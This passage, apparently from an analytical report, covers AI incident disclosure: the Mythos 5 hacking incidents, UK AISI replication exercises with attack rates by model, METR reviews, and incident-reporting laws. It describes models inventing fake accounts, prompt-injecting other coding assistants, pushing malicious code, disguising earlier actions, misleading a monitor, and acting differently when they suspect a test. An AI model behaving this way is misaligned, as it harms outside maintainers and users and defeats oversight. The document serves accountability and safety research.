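The investigators knew the maintainer was real, and people notice flaws more readily in arguments for a conclusion they know to be false, so they may have missed a few bad arguments that the maintainer was real. This could make the errors look more one-sided than they were, but I doubt it would change the comparison between models, because the same list applied to all of them. A stronger sign of bias in Mythos 5 is that it became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this. Anthropic had found a similar trend in the package incident.

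### Starting an attack and continuing one

UK AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the July attack was an isolated case. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, and the investigators counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table shows the results alongside those from the reconstruction of the July incident, where the models started with the attack already prepared.

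| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 exercises | Main reason it wrote for not attacking | Continued the attack in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Yes, in every attempt with 16 additions |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | Results excluded |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | Often |
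| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Often |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Often |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Often |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | No |

The 60% rate is much higher than anything UK AISI saw in July, probably in part because every exercise began with the model already stuck. It may still understate Mythos 5's willingness to attack, because in one run the model gave up when it couldn't get an e-mail account or pass GitHub's check for automated users. For the same reason, the low rates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 aren't reassuring, since a more capable model might get past such obstacles and an easier target might not have them. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of space for its transcript, so it might have attacked more often in longer tests.

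The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, almost never got as far as delivering an attack when they began the exercise themselves. But when UK AISI placed them just before the malicious submission, with the plan already made, they often went through with it (last column), even in conditions where they would say, if asked, that it would harm a real person.

This may also be why the two October investigations sound more different than they are. Kumari reports Anthropic's 0 to 13% as the rate at which other models *initiated* the attack, while UK AISI's reconstruction measured whether they *continued* it. Newer models seem much less likely to start the attack, but their tendency to keep going, which Anthropic had called recklessness, has weakened less. That tendency could matter a good deal, because people often hand an agent a half-finished task with a summary of the earlier work, sometimes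 written by another model.

The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When UK AISI asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether the attack would cause harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The evidence that Mythos 5.1 and the two OpenAI models knew better is therefore weaker.

We should also be careful with GPT-6 Astra's 32%, because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. UK AISI points out that the attacks were outside the model's instructions even in a simulation, but we can't assume it would make the same choices on a network it believed was real.

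### Why newer Claude models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute newer models' better behavior to better alignment, because those models were also much better at noticing that someone was testing their alignment. They don't claim that this awareness explains the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) therefore slightly overstates UK AISI's position when it describes Anthropic and UK AISI as disagreeing about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the better behavior.

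Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when the investigators asked afterwards, it correctly identified the test's purpose in 45% of answers. UK AISI found much higher awareness in the more recent Claude models. Its manual reading of transcripts also suggested that models generally don't attack when they suspect an alignment test, and that this may partly explain Opus 5.5's clean record in the reconstruction.

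Anthropic's best evidence for training is its September experiment with extra alignment exercises, because Anthropic deliberately changed the training. But it measured the result with another test, and the same exercises could in principle teach a model to recognise tests.

A rough calculation supports Anthropic here. Suppose training had only made the models better at spotting tests, so that Opus 5 would attack in 60% of runs when it suspected nothing, like Mythos 5, and never when it suspected a test. It would then have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%. Mythos 5.1, with a rate of 0.3%, would have to suspect one in 99.5% of runs. Rates of suspicion that high seem unlikely, unless the models often recognise a test without writing so. I guess that training accounts for a fair part of the improvement, at least in whether a model starts an attack.

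The arithmetic can't rule out awareness of being tested as a large factor. It also can't settle whether awareness contributed to Opus 5.5's refusal to continue the attack in the reconstruction, where UK AISI gives a specific reason to suspect it did. Comparing the runs in which a model suspected a test with the runs in which it didn't would take thousands of runs to produce enough attacks, because Opus 5 attacked in about one run in a hundred. A test with fewer clues that it is a test would be more useful, and UK AISI says it is working on more realistic simulations.

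How useful the review is to people using the newer models depends on why those models scored better. If training improved their behavior, Anthropic has at least partly fixed the problem that the incident exposed. But if they scored better because they recognized that they were being tested, they may behave like Mythos 5 in real tasks that don't look like tests, and the scores wouldn't show it.

### What the delay bought

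Some of the October work could not have been ready in September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it was the only model that never continued the attack in UK AISI's reconstruction. UK AISI also had to build its 100 exercises, and the two organisations had to agree on who could read unredacted transcripts. Because the two organisations published together, readers could compare two interpretations of the same run on the day they appeared, which they couldn't do with Anthropic's own incidents.

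The additional time gave readers a much firmer understanding of why Mythos 5 acted as it did, but it didn't overturn Anthropic's earlier conclusions about the model. UK AISI found the same biased reasoning and indifference to stronger evidence in a different attack, using a different method. Someone who read only the September assessment would have had a roughly accurate picture of how the model reasons.

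Without the review, readers would have known less about what Mythos 5 would do. It invented supporters and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with a prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system follow an outsider's instructions. These actions could have been described without running any replays, so delaying the experiments is easier to defend than delaying the description.

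Anthropic does seem to have changed its position on one general conclusion. In September it wrote that the misaligned behaviours were unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In October, in a statement quoted by The Indian Express, it said the underlying failures "are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these" and reflected wider issues with the model's conduct in evaluations. The two statements are compatible, since a failure can extend beyond hacking and still be rare in ordinary use, but the later one gives readers less reason to think the problem is confined to hacking exercises. Neither statement has been well tested yet. UK AISI says its results come from cybersecurity challenges and don't show how far the behaviour extends to other work.

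The October evidence also supports Anthropic's view that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment. Models from two companies made the same invalid arguments and showed the same persistence, to different degrees, so Mythos 5 looks like an extreme case of a common problem. This is only partly reassuring, because it also means that retiring one model won't remove the problem.

Kumari does not mention the October review returning to the September statements about coordination and concealment, but a news article could easily have left that out.

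## Can outside reviewers check what was left out?

An outside reviewer usually needs a company's records to find incidents that its report left out. A reviewer who checks only the finished report can tell whether the company accurately described the incidents it included, but not how many others there were, unless those are already public.

Suppose a company ran 500 hacking exercises last year and reported three incidents. If it hands over only the transcripts of those three, a reviewer can confirm them. If it hands over 480 transcripts, the reviewer might find a fourth incident but wouldn't know that 20 transcripts are missing. To notice the gap, the reviewer needs a separate count of the exercises, for example from the contractor's invoices or the logs of the computers that ran them.

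Staff can point to things that aren't on any list, such as a test that crashed before it saved a transcript, or a warning a colleague dismissed. They need permission to share confidential information, and they will probably say more if no manager is in the room. The reviewer also needs the right to publish. Without it, the company might fix the problem, but readers of the original report would never hear about it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 14 October METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

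According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants investigations of serious incidents to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and what in their training might explain their behaviour. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, and it wants companies to log incidents systematically. A log would be especially useful for finding omissions, because staff would record an incident before anyone had decided whether it belonged in a report.

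UK AISI didn't need Anthropic's records of the July incident because it had run the tests itself. Anthropic could postpone its own analysis, but it couldn't keep the incident from readers. However, an outside tester sees only its own tests, and a developer can decline to give it a model.

### Three METR engagements

METR's work on the 2026 incidents and on Anthropic's August risk report gave it very different kinds of access.

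| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | Misalignment chapter of Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 26 August | Announced 9 September | Published 20 October |
| Records | Agents' reasoning and messages from a set range of dates | Transcripts, including some from outside the incident window | The internal version of the report |
| Staff | Reviewers spent six days at OpenAI | Employees may share confidential information | Not used as a source |
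| Control over publication | OpenAI made redactions | Not mentioned in Anthropic's summary of the agreement | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither |
| Outcome | A detailed account of the attack | Completion unclear | Questions about method, but agreement that risk was low |

On paper, the agreement on Anthropic's incidents is the best suited to finding omissions. Anthropic said METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents as well, so it could look for others, including milder ones that Anthropic had judged not worth reporting. With only the transcripts of the four incidents, METR could correct Anthropic's interpretation but couldn't find a fifth. METR also agreed to investigate the little-studied January incident.

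The OpenAI investigation was shorter and concerned an attack that was already public. Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. In July, OpenAI said its agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a test, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. These outside reviewers improved OpenAI's account of a known incident, but they couldn't have found an omitted incident outside the dates they studied.

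The October reviewers had the least material to examine. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers in that position could notice an incident that Anthropic had cut from the public version, but not one that staff had left out of both versions. The blogger thezvi summarized the review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

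METR had more information for some earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February report, METR had five passages that were missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's reviews can therefore draw on quite different material, even when they cover only a report.

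Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company requested no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed, although METR made minor edits after Anthropic's feedback. This is reassuring about their review but less so about the arrangement, because readers see only the reviews that a company does not veto. If a company vetoed one review in five, the reviewers who wrote the other four could all truthfully report that it had not vetoed theirs.

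### How the January incident came to light

Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth incident while assembling records for METR. This is the best evidence so far that outside review can uncover an omission, though METR itself didn't find the incident.

METR's request probably helped because it gave staff a different task. In July they had searched for incidents and missed a transcript that fell outside the search. To collect records for METR in August, they had to ask what records existed. The discovery also prompted the much larger search of 481 million transcripts, which might have come later or not at all without the request.

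But the episode doesn't show that METR would have found the incident on its own. If staff had overlooked the same transcripts again, METR might never have received them. The company also assembles the records, so it sees them before the reviewer does. Anthropic reported what it found, but a less candid company could have withheld those transcripts.

METR's March review of the Opus 4.6 risk report had not revealed the January incident. The exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which began a few weeks after the incident, had not revealed it either.

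That exercise did produce much information about other incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought and extensive non-public information. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes, fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. METR said that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

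### Omissions METR has found

METR has found smaller omissions in Anthropic's reports. In March it noticed that some minor misbehaviour had been left out, and in November it found another kind of omission by comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private report, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

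The public sentence fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out how easily that guess could be wrong. Because the estimate was so close to two, that uncertainty was arguably the most important thing to tell readers. METR could see the omission because it had both versions. Similarly, a reviewer might find that a company mentioned an incident in its private report but wrote in its public report only that no "major" incident occurred.

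The missing caveat was also relevant to the formal judgement of whether Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Readers who knew about Anthropic's private doubts would have been less surprised by METR's view on the threshold.

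The investigation behind these findings went much deeper than the October review. It took METR 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express, and included interviews with employees. Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had also secured the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they can see roughly how much of the argument depends on it.

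### Claude's review of Anthropic's own assessments

Anthropic also asks Claude to look for omissions, as it did with the draft assessment of Opus 4.8. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August risk report contains about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

A model can read internal material much faster than a person, and Anthropic can run a model review before every publication and print the criticism beside the text. A model inside the company can also draw on evidence that most outsiders never see, as Mythos Preview did in its request for clearer use of findings about Opus 4.8's internals.

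Anthropic trains the reviewer, chooses what it reads, writes its instructions and decides whether to publish its answer. A company could run the review ten times and publish only the mildest result. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but readers cannot rule it out.

It is also unclear how candid the reviewing model will be. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when told that the operators wouldn't see the answer. That experiment concerned the model's own actions, so the result may not apply to a review of somebody else's report, but it is a reason to test whether a reviewing model criticises Anthropic less when it expects Anthropic to read the review.

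Anthropic could measure how well these reviews catch omissions by deleting known incidents from drafts, leaving them in the supporting records, and counting how many Claude notices. If Claude caught most of them, a review that found no omissions would be more convincing. But the test wouldn't cover incidents that are also missing from the records, as the January one was.

### What has followed the September pledges

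In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic already had a small precedent for this, as a METR researcher had spent weeks there testing the software the company uses to monitor its AI agents, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

Anthropic has since put part of its pledge into practice. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague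 working on alignment risk.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are considerably better than those for the November assessment, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That assessment was separate and began earlier, so its heavy redactions don't show how Anthropic will apply the new terms.

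Evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The first two restrictions could make it much harder to check for omissions. Without customer data, evaluators may have to rely on Anthropic's own monitoring to learn about incidents in ordinary use. And if lawyers direct the investigation of an incident, some of the records may be privileged, including those of how staff decided what to publish.

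METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

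OpenAI does not appear to have announced a comparable team. CNA carried a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

### Who pays, and who chooses

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

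Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could still leave an awkward incident out of a report to avoid offending a business partner. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. This would remove the fee, but Anthropic could still choose which evaluators to let in.

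Even an unpaid reviewer might soften its findings in order to be invited back. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further and said that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. But these disagreements were about the pace of research, and a reviewer could face more pressure over an undisclosed incident with identifiable victims.

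### Small teams and borrowed search tools

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of process. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, but still thinks the arrangement is better than nothing.

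The numbers support him if reviewers have to read everything themselves. Six people who each read ten transcripts every working day for eight weeks would get through 2,400 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search. If they chose at random, they would have a 1.7% chance of reading any particular run. Ten a day is also optimistic, given how long some of these runs are.

Instead of sampling at random, reviewers can concentrate on poorly monitored tests, ask staff what worried them and use automated searches for the rest. Three people produced a useful account of the attack on Hugging Face within a few weeks, although they could hardly have read 70,000 messages and files by hand. A small team can investigate a suspicion well, but will find it much harder to establish that nothing is missing.

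To search transcripts automatically, the team would have to rely on tools, and the most convenient ones are Anthropic's. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's Claude-based monitors, and that monitor would presumably make the same mistake if METR used it. Reviewers could use another company's model, but Anthropic might reasonably object to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

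Outsiders can also test the company's monitoring tools. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming, and concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on a model's written reasoning revealing its misbehavior, and Mythos 5's reasoning did not. A test like METR's can miss some of a monitor's weaknesses even when it finds others.

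EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If METR reports that it searched Anthropic's records and found nothing missing, outsiders can't repeat the search. They could still judge it better if METR published its search method and how often it caught incidents planted as a test.

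Even when reviewers find and publish something, the company decides what to do about it. Days after METR's November report, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that still did not treat the research threshold as crossed. thezvi strongly objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic has a partial defence, because METR's headline estimate involved a newer internal model, and the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the released one. Readers could at least compare the two accounts, because METR was free to publish its disagreement.

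## What do laws and company policies require?

An outside reviewer can publish a disagreement but usually can't make a company disclose an incident. Governments could require disclosure, but none of the laws covered here would have required Anthropic to publish an account of either Mythos 5's package upload or UK AISI's July incident. European rules probably required a confidential report on the package upload. The three American state laws require reports only for much greater harm, or for a kind of deception that neither event clearly involved.

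A company can report an incident in full to a regulator and still leave it out of its published assessments. The last two columns of this table therefore cover separate duties.

| Rule | Incidents it covers | Report to the regulator | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | Injury or death from loss of control or unauthorised access to a model, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Not the report; a yearly anonymised summary goes to the Legislature and Governor from 2027 |
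| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Annual state reports from 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2028) | Probably much the same | Attorney general and emergency agency, within 72 hours | Annual state reports from 2029; redacted audit reports |
| EU AI Act, as applied in its code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches | European AI Office, within 2 to 15 days, then in stages | Not the report; sometimes a summary of the company's risk assessment |

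### California's definition of an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most of the definition depends on harm. It covers death or bodily injury that results from losing control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it works). It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight can qualify only if it causes harm above that threshold.

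One part of the definition requires a company to report certain deception by a model even if it causes no harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

The package upload would almost certainly not have required a report. There is no sign that it injured anyone or caused damage anywhere near $1 billion, and the attack was aimed at users of a public software registry, not at Anthropic. Mythos 5 arguably also got around Anthropic's monitoring by misleading one of its monitors, but that happened after the upload, and the model's reasoning showed no sign of intent.

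UK AISI's incident involved much clearer deception. Mythos 5 invented several people and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But it deceived a software maintainer and other members of the public, and this part of the law counts only deception of the developer. Even deceiving UK AISI might not have counted, because UK AISI was testing the model and did not develop it.

The exception for evaluations is narrow. It applies only to the part about deception, so a company would still have to report a test in which a model injured someone. It also covers only tests meant to provoke that deception. If a model disabled its developer's monitoring during an ordinary hacking exercise, the company could not easily rely on the exception, because the exercise was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.

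Whether a company must report an incident can therefore depend on luck. If one of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package had belonged to a hospital, and that system's failure had injured a patient, Anthropic would probably have had to report a loss of control, even though the model's behavior would have been the same.

Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. It doesn't have to do so for the definition of an incident.

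The 15-day deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that is slow to find an incident can still meet it. For the January incident, the 15 days would have begun in August. It may also be unclear when a company has discovered something. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that, by OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed its agents' unauthorised communication in late May but did not escalate it. If the law had covered that event, a regulator might have counted the 15 days from May and OpenAI from July.

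### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the 72-hour deadline is one of the marked differences from California's law. The definitions are much closer, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the same four kinds of incident, including deception of the developer outside an evaluation. If that summary is right, neither the package upload nor UK AISI's incident would have been reportable in New York, even if the law had been in force.

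A shorter deadline would give the state less analysis. Anthropic had identified the package upload by 24 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have passed by 27 July, long before it ran its experiments. New York requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

California requires the same information. A developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. So it wouldn't breach the reporting rule if it filed one paragraph, promised in a blog post to do a fuller review, and never completed that review.

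Substantially the same core requirements apply in Illinois from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says reports would go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. The two offices must publish their first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2029, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

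Illinois also requires outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that an audit report must describe its methodology and the kind of information the auditors reviewed, and that the lead auditor must certify the results. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

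Of the three state laws, this one comes closest to requiring a public statement of what was reviewed. A reader could learn, for instance, that the auditors had seen summaries of tests but no transcripts. But the statement would describe the audit, so the company could still leave a known incident out of its own alignment assessment without disclosing the omission.

Federal rules could change where companies send incident reports. New York's new office may approve federal laws or guidance as alternative reporting standards, according to Davis Polk. California may do the same if the federal standard is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. The federal standard doesn't have to require companies to report to California, so the state might never receive the reports.

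### Staged reports in the European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and companies can follow it to comply with the Act. The Commission published a matching report form in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

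The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives a company two days to send an initial report if its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company has done about it. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must submit a final report analyzing the root cause and the model outputs that led to the incident.

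If the company doesn't yet have some of the required information, it must state in its report what is missing. UK AISI's August report similarly left open what the agents had believed.

The package upload probably met the code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach. The code specifically mentions cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 also used one vendor's credentials to get further into that vendor's infrastructure. Anthropic could argue that the breach wasn't serious, because the package was online only briefly and apparently reached only vendors that deliberately scan new software. If Anthropic became aware of the breach on 24 July, an initial report would have been due by 29 July, the day before Anthropic published its account.

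UK AISI's incident fits better as a "near miss", which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Mythos 5's attack could have done serious harm if the maintainer had accepted the code. A near miss doesn't require its own incident report. However, some of Mythos 5's other actions had limited effects outside the test, and a regulator might have judged those differently.

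If a regulator had treated the case as a serious breach, Anthropic would have faced the kind of deadlines its September promise lacked. It was already investigating on 4 August, so its initial report would have been due no later than 9 August. If the incident was still unresolved, updates would have followed by about 6 September and 4 October. The AI Office could have followed the work while readers waited for the October review.

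The deadline for the final report depends on when the company resolves the incident by taking corrective measures. An investigation could therefore continue for a year, though the company would have to keep sending updates. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, remarks that one would expect the Commission's form to show clearly whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without such a field, readers could more easily assume that an early explanation is settled.

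The code also requires a "Model Report", in which the company explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The company must update the report within a reasonable time if there is good reason to think that events have materially undermined this justification. The code lists near misses as one example of such events. This is probably the European rule that applies most strongly to UK AISI's incident, because Mythos 5's willingness to deceive strangers was relevant to any argument that its risks were acceptable, even though the attack failed.

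The regulator also gets some evidence that the company didn't choose. A Model Report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk. If UK AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 had been one of Anthropic's own evaluations, five random transcripts would have had a 71% chance of including at least one of the nine bad runs, but only a 12% chance of including the worst one. If an incident happened in only one run in 10,000, five samples would have a 0.05% chance of including it. For rare incidents, the regulator must therefore either rely on the company to disclose what it knows or ask for many more samples.

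### Who can read the reports

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. State officials may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor or federal agencies, but CalMatters (2025) reports that officials may first redact information that companies call trade secrets. The state's yearly summary combines incidents and removes names. Readers might learn from it that companies reported three incidents involving deception, but not which company had left one out of its published assessment.

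The developer must also send California a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This summary is also confidential. The state could learn from it about an unreleased model that no system card covers, but the law requires a summary of risk, not a list of incidents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a company to publish summaries of its Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries need only contain high-level descriptions, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require the company to publish its incident reports.

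Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company has reported anything. In August, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about its first three incidents and complained that it had not yet released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar answered on 2 September that the company had not addressed whether it had disclosed such events to any government body. Anthropic may have filed a European report on time, but readers can't tell from this correspondence.

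Casar also asked which period, models and kinds of test the first search of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that its three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the January incident. Staff had found it in August, but the published dates don't show whether that was before the company replied to Congress.

The member of Congress also asked Anthropic to commit to a report as detailed as OpenAI's, with the results of its experiments and METR's findings in full, and to say when it would appear. His letter covered the three July incidents, not UK AISI's, and a letter from a member of Congress can't compel an answer. Still, his questions are good ones to ask about any assessment that leaves something out.

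### When a selective assessment could be misleading

California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk. The rule doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

This would be difficult to apply to Anthropic's September assessment. Its statements about coordination and concealment were accurate for the four incidents it covered, and Anthropic had disclosed the omission, which supports a defence of good faith. The company could also argue that it was describing particular incidents rather than estimating catastrophic risk.

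That last argument became less convincing in August, when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If incidents can change a company's estimate of catastrophic risk, leaving one out can make a published estimate misleading. The clearest violation would be for a company to privately raise its estimate because of an incident, then publish the old estimate without mentioning the incident.

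Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general would have to find out about the omission first. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their company to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. This might cover an employee who knew that a public risk estimate left out an important incident.

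A contractor's employee would have less protection. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports. In Anthropic's first three incidents, Irregular could plausibly have provided evidence that Anthropic might have lacked or overlooked. The state will take reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public, but a contractor that depends on a developer's business might hesitate to send one.

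### Redactions and omissions in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The version in effect from 8 July sets fairly detailed rules for the risk reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months, but it doesn't require the company to list the incidents it leaves out or to set a date for a review it has postponed.

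The policy requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public risk report, and Anthropic aims to give a brief reason. For example, one entry on the contents page of its February report reads "[Appendix redacted]". But a redaction removes text that staff have already written, so if they never wrote about an incident, there is no redaction to disclose.

Omitting an incident can also exempt a report from the policy's strictest form of outside review. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The policy counts a report as significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. A report that simply leaves out an equally important incident wouldn't count as redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps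 oversee the company, can request a review anyway, but it would need some reason to ask.

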